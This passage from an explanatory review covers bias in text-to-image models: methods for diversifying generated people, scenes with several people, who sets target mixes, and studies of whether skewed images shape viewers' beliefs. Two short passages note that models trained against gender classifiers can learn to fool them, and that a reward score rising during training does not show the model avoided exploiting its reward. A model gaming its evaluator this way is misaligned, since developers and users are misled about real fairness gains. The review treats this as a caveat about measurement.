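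A prompt for a German soldier in 1943 mentions no race, so software that looks only for demographic words would treat it as neutral. But a human reader can infer a lot about who should appear from the date and the army. A product that diversifies its images has to recognise such cues, and its developers have to decide how it should treat prompts where the history is less clear.

### Projecting the embedding

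Fu and colleagues' own method, FairImagen, leaves the words alone and changes the numbers that the text encoder produces from them. It starts with a small set of prompts that state a group, such as "a lady playing computer". The researchers encode these prompts and find the directions in which the groups' embeddings differ. They then compute a projection, a matrix P that keeps as much of the other variation as possible:

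minimise −(variation kept by P) + λ × (group differences kept by P)

A higher λ removes more information about the group but puts less weight on preserving the rest of the prompt. The system applies the projection to each new prompt's embedding before generating an image. Removing gender information alone tends to produce androgynous people, so the method also adds a random push along one group's direction.

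On the same 100 jobs, FairImagen raised the average share of the less common gender from 8% to 28%. A model that generated men and women at random would average only about 39% on sets of 12 images, so FairImagen closed around two-thirds of the gap to that level. The score for matching the prompt fell from 0.785 to 0.771, and the image quality score fell from 0.574 to 0.541. Racial balance improved less, from 0.193 to 0.389 on a scale where 1 means equal shares. It reached only 0.320 when the method was used to correct gender and race together.

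Fu and colleagues also tried prompts such as "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". Naming a gender in each prompt produced some images of women, while FairImagen's images stayed mostly male. The researchers regard this as a strength because the method leaves well-founded associations in place. But the projection has no information about history. If it keeps images of the Pope male because the prompt's embedding is strongly male, it may also do so for a job whose embedding is strongly male only because of a stereotype.

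### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, mostly by adding a small set of trainable weights to the text encoder. In each round:

1. The model generates a batch of images for a job, and a classifier estimates the gender of each face.
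2. The method works out the smallest set of changes that would bring the batch to the target. If eight of ten people are men and the target is an even split, it will usually pick the three least clearly male faces to become women.
3. Training adjusts the weights to produce those changes. Penalties keep the rest of each image close to what the original model draws from the same noise, and keep the faces realistic.

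In the third step, calculating exactly how each weight affects the finished image requires working through every denoising step, and the numbers grow so large that training fails. Shen and colleagues instead treat each denoising step as if it were independent of the others, which makes the calculation stable.

The training used 1,000 jobs, and the test used 50 others. The average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 67 percentage points to 23, or roughly from an 83:17 split to 62:38. The score for matching the prompt didn't change. Training only five artificial words placed in front of the prompt reduced the gap to 24 points.

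Fine-tuning the U-Net instead gave a gap of 22 points, but it could damage skin texture, and the model got better at producing faces that the classifier labelled as one gender but people saw as the other. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend changing the parts that process language. When any method trains a model against a classifier, a better score may partly come from images that fool the classifier.

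Another option is to calculate new weights directly. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the matrices that carry information from the prompt into the U-Net. For "doctor", they set a new target output by adding some of the output for "female" or "male" to the old one. They then choose the matrix W that minimises

Σ (W × edited word − new target)² + Σ (W × other word − old output)²

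The first sum covers the jobs to change, and the second covers words that should keep their meaning. The equation has an exact solution, which takes less than a minute to compute. The method then generates test images, measures the gender split and adjusts the targets. Once a job is within five points of an even split, the method adds it to the second group, so that correcting teachers doesn't undo the correction for doctors.

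Across 35 jobs, the split went from about 83:17 to 61:39, about as good as fine-tuning. But other researchers got much weaker results with the same method. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, it reduced the gap only from 67 points to 59. In *HoloFair*, which tested trait words such as "professional" and "poor" as well as neutral prompts, it left the overall diversity score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost unchanged, at 0.651 compared with 0.655. This is most likely because the edit mainly affects the words on its list. Smith and colleagues point out that the field has no standard benchmark for remedies, so each paper tends to use its own test.

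### Rewarding balanced images

The most recent of these methods uses reinforcement learning, as preference training does, but rewards balance instead of popularity. In Fair-GRPO, the training method introduced in *HoloFair*, the model generates N images for a neutral prompt, and classifiers label the gender, age and race of each person. An image's reward for gender is

reward = log((N − n) / n)

where n is the number of images in the batch that show the same gender. If eight of ten images show men, each man earns −1.39 and each woman +1.39. At five each, both earn zero, so there is nothing left to gain. The rewards for age and race work the same way after an adjustment for having more than two groups. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version, and the training prompts number 10,000.

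The overall score combines two measures of diversity, one for neutral prompts and one for the trait words that give the least diverse images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the neutral-prompt measure rose from 0.732 to 0.822 and the trait-word measure from 0.371 to 0.558. An automatic aesthetic score dropped slightly, from 5.79 to 5.76, and the images matched their prompts about as well as before.

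The same classifiers supply both the reward and these test results, which is the weakness that Shen and colleagues' U-Net experiment exposed. The paper argues that the model didn't learn to exploit the reward, since the fairness score rose steadily during training. But the score would rise in the same way if the model were learning to exploit the classifiers' errors, so labels from people would be better evidence.

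### From jobs to other prompts, and from gender to race

Shen and colleagues' training on job titles carried over to job prompts written in other styles. On 40 such prompts from web captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", the gender gap fell from 60 to 32 points. For sports and personal descriptions, they added those prompts to the training instead of testing whether a correction for jobs would spread. These are the results of training on everything at once:

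| Prompts | Gender gap, before | Gender gap, after | Race gap, before | Race gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 67 | 23 | 42 | 10 |
| Jobs with added style and context | 41 | 31 | 37 | 19 |
| Sports | 56 | 37 | 38 | 11 |
| Personal descriptions | 37 | 18 | 36 | 13 |

The race gap is the average difference between the shares of four groups, so its maximum is 50 points. Gender in sports was harder to correct than gender in jobs, even though sports were part of the training, so there is little reason to expect a model trained only on jobs to draw more women mowing lawns.

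Fair-GRPO gives better evidence of transfer, because its training used neutral prompts and the improvement extended to trait words. Some of the improvement may reflect a change in the default person rather than weaker links to particular traits. Prompt rewriting avoids the problem, since it doesn't depend on what the model has learned about a concept. For "a smiling person", Nizam and Davis's baseline images showed the two lightest skin types more than 80% of the time, while their system showed all six types in nearly equal shares. For prompts about crime, where the baseline skewed towards darker skin, every type came within two percentage points of its target.

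Correcting bias in one trait can leave bias in another unchanged or make it worse. When Shen and colleagues trained for gender alone, the race gap went from 42 to 44 points, and when they trained for race alone, the gender gap rose from 67 to 74. Training for both reduced the gaps to 16 and 9 points, but it also made the people younger. A classifier placed 14.7% of them in the older group, from about 40 up, compared with 20.2% before. Adding a 25% target for that group raised its share to 24.8%. Developers therefore have to measure traits that the correction wasn't meant to change.

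The words that developers add to fix one trait can skew another. Gandikota and colleagues got 48% men for "a black person" and 96% for "a native american person". A product that added both descriptions equally often to balance race would draw more men. "Person" gave 50% men, but "successful person" gave 88%, so balancing the results for "person" doesn't balance every phrase that contains it.

### Scenes with several people

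A model that looks balanced when it draws one person can still assign stereotyped roles when it draws two people together. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024) tested this with prompts for two people in contrasting roles. The study relied on DALL-E 3 because Stable Diffusion usually failed to draw both people. Its part on power within organisations used 216 generated images that paired senior and junior roles from the same field. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, report that over 74% of the 2024 study's two-person images showed gender stereotypes about jobs, even though the same model could go against those stereotypes in images of one person.

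The effect of Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning carried over to prompts for two or three people with the same job. The gender gap fell from 43 to 18 points for pairs and from 42 to 16 for groups of three. These figures count every face across all the images, so they don't show whether individual images are mixed. If half of the images show two women and the other half show two men, the gap is zero, although no image contains both a woman and a man.

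Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön show that this can happen in practice. They generated 4,500 images per method on FLUX.1-dev, with two to four people in each, and measured diversity within images separately from the overall skew:

| Method | Diversity within images (higher is better) | Overall race skew (lower is better) | Overall gender skew (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.748 | 0.608 |
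| Same push for the whole image | 0.285 | 0.079 | 0.434 |
| FairImagen | 0.534 | 0.744 | 0.574 |
| Separate push for each person | 0.794 | 0.299 | 0.504 |

The second method, Embedding Arithmetic, adds one demographic direction to the prompt's embedding. It nearly eliminated the overall race skew, but only by making everyone in an image look alike. It would rank first for both race and gender in an audit based on face counts across the whole set of images.

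FairImagen reduced the race skew on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 0.615 to 0.385 but had little effect on FLUX.1-dev. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön had to make their own adaptation of it for these models, so a better adaptation might have a larger effect.

Their own method works on each person separately. FLUX.1-dev runs normally for the first few of its 21 steps. A small network then uses the model's attention to find the region each person occupies, and the method assigns each of them a gender and race at random. For the next six steps, the model makes an extra prediction for each person, using an embedding pushed towards the assigned group. The method applies the resulting change only inside that person's region:

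final prediction = normal prediction + strength × Σ (person's prediction − normal prediction) × person's region

In a study, 65 raters chose these images as the more diverse about nine times out of ten, whichever method they were compared with. Overall gender balance improved modestly, since a skew of 0.504 still means about 75% of the people were of one gender. Generating an image of three people took 14.6 seconds instead of 7.8, and the method was less reliable in crowded scenes with four or more people.

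It also ignores what the user asked for, so it would still assign genders at random for "four male doctors", repeating Gemini's mistake in a simpler form. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön suggest adding a program that reads the prompt first and switches off the correction for any trait the user specified. That would work for the prompt about four doctors but not for the one about a German soldier, because it specifies no race.

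### Who should set the target?

Nizam and Davis would leave the choice of target to the user. They argue that people reasonably disagree about what fair representation means, and that the right mix depends on the purpose of the picture. A teacher illustrating a history lesson and a hospital recruiting nurses might want different mixes. Their system records the target, its sources and the language model's confidence, so others can check what the system was meant to produce. DALL-E 3's users couldn't see or choose a target, and asking the system to leave the prompt alone didn't work.

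User control also makes exclusion easier. One of Nizam and Davis's test settings gives most or all of the images to a single group. They included it to see how far the controls would go, but they acknowledge that an advertiser could use it to keep a group out of a campaign. The system mostly makes this more convenient, since an advertiser can already do much the same by writing "white" in every prompt.

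A more serious objection is that most users will never choose a target. Smith and colleagues complain that prompt-based remedies shift responsibility for fairness onto users, and someone who wants a quick picture of a doctor is unlikely to take on that responsibility. Those users will get whatever default the developer chose. Nizam and Davis's system also has a default, and the language model may get the statistics behind it wrong.

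The remedy partly determines who can choose the target mix of people. Fine-tuning and weight editing build the target into the model, so it applies to everyone, including people who run the model outside the product, and changing it takes more training or editing. Prompt rewriting can use a different target for each request, so it is the natural way to give users control, but anyone with the model's weights can skip it. A developer could combine the two by training the model towards a published default and using prompt rewriting to let users override it for a particular set of images.

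## Do skewed images change what people believe?

Much of the case for changing a model's defaults depends on the assumption that skewed pictures affect the people who see them. This could mean that viewers notice the skew, change their estimate of who does a job, or treat people differently. One effect doesn't guarantee another, since viewers can change their estimate without noticing the skew, or notice it and discount it.

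There is little evidence on whether people notice that images are skewed. A reader cannot see a skew in a single image, such as one male doctor in a leaflet. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites earlier evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender bias in image search results.

People may also misjudge how much a biased system influences them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 120 people estimated the movement of dots while working with different algorithms. A biased algorithm changed their answers as much as an accurate one did, but they said the biased one had influenced them less.

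### Experiments with generated images

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four preregistered survey experiments in the United States. Participants looked at six generated people, answered questions about each one's appearance, and then estimated a percentage. Some saw ordinary images from SDXL, and others saw images from versions modified to draw more varied people. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any images.

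| Percentage to estimate | Ordinary images | Varied images | Effect of ordinary images | Effect of varied images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people among chefs, dietitians or journalists | Six White people | One person of each of six races | Not significant | Lower estimate |
| Men among accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors | Six men | Three men, three women | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
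| Middle Eastern men with beards | Six bearded men | Varied facial hair | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
| Middle Eastern women with head covers | Six covered women | Three covered, three not | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |

The main text shows the sizes of these effects only in a chart. AlDahoul and colleagues chose sample sizes to detect medium-sized effects, so the all-White images may have had a small effect that the study missed. Telling participants that the images came from an artist instead of AI made no significant difference.

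The researchers describe the lower estimates as reduced bias, but lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. Anyone who estimated the White share of American chefs from the varied images would say 17%, which is far too low. Participants had also just reported the race and gender of all six people, so they may have guessed what the study was about.

Glickman and Sharot used a less direct question. On each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six people (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers, three at a time, for 1.5 seconds per set. White men appeared in 85% of these images. Afterwards, participants chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes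 differ by about seven percentage points (p = 0.02, Cohen's d = 0.46). The experiment had only 100 participants across both groups, but a follow-up with a slightly different task gave similar results.

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these studies, with 1,881 participants in three experiments. Participants believed they were testing a new image generator. They picked prompts from a list, saw four images for each, and said how many looked like real photos. The list included six stereotypically male jobs, such as physicist, and six stereotypically female ones, such as nurse. Sim and colleagues controlled how many of the four images showed women.

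Participants then took an Implicit Association Test on gender and brilliance. A score of zero means they sorted words equally fast whether "men" or "women" shared a key with "brilliant", and a higher score means a stronger link between men and brilliance.

| Images shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No image task | – | 0.18 | – |
| All four match the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
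| Three of four match it | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women, two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four contradict it | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped images did not raise the scores. The confidence intervals rule out an increase of more than about 0.16 standard deviations, so this short exposure had at most a small effect on the test.

Images that contradicted the stereotype lowered the score in Study 1 (p = 0.009, d = 0.29). In Study 2, the score was lower than for people who did no image task (p = 0.049), but not significantly lower than for people who saw objects. In Study 3, the effect disappeared. Sim and colleagues suggest that participants were tired of news about diversity and AI in February 2025, but they could not test this. The three comparisons with the objects group average to a drop of about 0.04, but the margin of error is slightly larger, so the true effect could be zero.

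The images also had no significant effect on whether people said that men are more brilliant. This is compatible with the findings of AlDahoul and colleagues, because Sim and colleagues did not ask how many physicists are men. Seeing four male physicists could change someone's answer to that question without changing their view of men's intelligence.

### What image search adds

Researchers have studied the effects of image search for longer. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked Americans what percentage of the people in various jobs are women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people search results with an altered gender mix and asked again. The fitted equation was

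new estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × old estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the results

Replacing a page of men with a page of women therefore raised the estimate by about seven percentage points, with a margin of error of about five. A more realistic change, from 25% to 50% women, would raise it by less than two points. People's first estimates were already quite accurate, which limited how much the pictures could inform them.

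The effects were larger for jobs that people knew nothing about. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) used four obscure jobs, including peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). In the main experiment, 130 participants saw images of either 90% men or equal numbers of men and women. Participants named a woman as the more likely member of the profession in 58% of answers after the balanced images, compared with 31% after the mostly male ones. They also chose a female applicant over a male one about 25 percentage points more often after the balanced images.

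However, most of that difference came from the balanced images. The mostly male images barely changed people's answers, because people already assumed that a peruker was a man. In a second experiment, mostly male images made the answers more male, but mostly female images shifted them about three times as far in the other direction.

This asymmetry makes sense if people move part of the way from what they expect towards what they see. Suppose someone thinks 80% of engineers are men and moves 7% of the way. Pictures of only men would raise the estimate by 1.4 percentage points, while pictures of only women would lower it by 5.6. This could also explain why the all-White images had no clear effect in AlDahoul and colleagues' experiment. By this reasoning, stereotyped images do more to maintain existing beliefs than to create new ones, except where people have no firm beliefs.

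In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 Americans use Google to find either images or news text about 22 occupations, and rate each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male). A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. The average strength of the gender association was about the same in the text and control groups, and 0.06 higher in the image group. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which was rated −0.32 after text and −0.62 after images.

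The image group also scored 0.11 higher than the control group on a test of implicit associations between men and science and between women and the liberal arts, but did not differ significantly from the text group. Sim and colleagues found no such increase, perhaps because their participants rated realism, while Guilbeault and colleagues' participants had to think about gender after every search.

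### Searching and generating

Search results usually show real people, so they are at least weak evidence about who does a job. A careful viewer would ignore generated images when estimating how many engineers are women, because the people in them don't exist. The result for the AI label suggests that viewers don't make this distinction, though some may have paid no attention to the label.

Generators can also be more skewed than image search. In Kay and colleagues' results from 2013, a job that was half female would have had about 45% women in its images. In the images Sim and colleagues generated in 2024, at least 75% of the people shown for each of the 12 jobs matched the stereotype.

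People who generate images have more control than people who only look at them. They can ask for a woman, try again, or pick one picture from several. None of the three experiments with generated images let participants write their own prompts, so they show the effect of looking at AI images better than the effect of making them.

The user's choice of image also affects what other people see. Kay and colleagues asked people to pick a picture for a business presentation and found that they favoured the gender that was more common in the job. In their model, when a job is 90% one gender, a picture of that gender has roughly twice the odds of being chosen as an otherwise similar picture of the other gender. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports a related effect with AI images, based on five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American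 adults. People were more likely to choose a stereotyped image when more of the available images were stereotyped. Participants who were made aware of the stereotypes corrected their choices only when they considered the stereotype harmful.

When Sim and colleagues asked participants to choose a policy for image generators, 44% wanted images to match the real workforce, 32% wanted equal numbers of men and women, and only 4% wanted images that reversed stereotypes.

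### Does it last, and does it affect behaviour?

Most of these studies measured beliefs within minutes of showing the pictures. Guilbeault and colleagues repeated the implicit test three days later, and only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. They call their implicit results suggestive, partly because the scores were less stable across their studies than people's stated beliefs. Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows whether the effect they found lasts.

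The effect of repeated exposure could build up over years, or it could level off quickly, so that seeing more pictures of male doctors has no further effect. Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more often also expressed more sexist views, but this doesn't show that the images caused those views. For example, men scored higher than women on most of the measures of sexism and may also use generators more.

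The evidence about behaviour is weaker still. Implicit scores are a poor substitute for observing what people do. Sim and colleagues cite research in which people with higher scores tend to behave in more biased ways, but this correlation doesn't show that lowering someone's score for a few minutes would make them behave more fairly. Vlasceanu and Amodio came closer by asking participants to make a hiring decision. But the decision was hypothetical, and participants had just said who was more likely to do the job. They also knew almost nothing else about the job, whereas a real employer has CVs and interviews.

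*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) tested the effect of AI writing assistants, rather than images, on career advice. Students wrote essays recommending a career for a person described in a biography. With a biased assistant, 71% of the essays recommended a job that fitted the stereotype of the person's gender, compared with 39% with a neutral assistant and 45% in the control group. Written suggestions can evidently influence advice about a particular person, but an assistant that helps to write the advice influences it more directly than a picture of a stranger would.

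The image experiments all used artificial tasks, so they can't show what happens in advertising, schools or newsrooms. An employer could run a more realistic test by randomly varying the people pictured in a job advertisement and counting how many women apply. That would show whether skewed pictures reduce women's opportunities as well as misrepresent them.

### Do generated images make the next model worse?

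Generated pictures end up on the web, where developers may collect them to train new models. A common worry is that each model will therefore be more skewed than the last. For a single job, the share of women in the new training data is

new share = (1 − s) × share in real pictures + s × share in generated pictures

where s is the fraction of the pictures that are generated. Suppose women make up 30% of the real pictures and 20% of the generated ones. If a tenth of the new data is generated, the share falls only to 29%.

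Now suppose every model draws women at two-thirds of their share in its training data. Half of each new training set comes from the previous model, and the other half is real pictures, 30% of which show women. The share of women in the models' output falls from 20% to 15% over many rounds and then stops falling, because each training set still includes real pictures. It approaches zero only if no real pictures remain. If the models reproduced their data faithfully, the share would stay at 30% however many generated pictures there were.

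The loop therefore needs a source of exaggeration, but much of the exaggeration in Stable Diffusion disappeared when Seshadri and colleagues matched captions to prompts. Users could still add exaggeration by publishing the most stereotyped images they get. The loop could also weaken stereotypes, since images from a product like DALL-E 3, which drew mostly female doctors, would add female doctors to the web.

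Experiments have tested parts of this process. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* covers the extreme case, where the training data contains no real pictures, and even there the published example drifted towards showing more women.

Glickman and Sharot tested a feedback loop between people and a classifier. Participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and answered "sad" 53% of the time, though the correct rate was 50%. A classifier trained on their answers labeled the groups "sad" 65% of the time. When new participants worked with this classifier, their rate of "sad" answers rose from 50% to 56% on average, and to 61% by the end.

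The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with the same three-point bias, its bias stayed at three points. When they trained it on random labels with that bias, it classified every group as sad. A classifier has to give one answer, so a slight bias can decide every unclear case, whereas an image generator can vary its output. Glickman and Sharot's Stable Diffusion experiment tested only the effect of images on people. They describe it as demonstrating a feedback loop, but they didn't train a new image model on anything those people produced.
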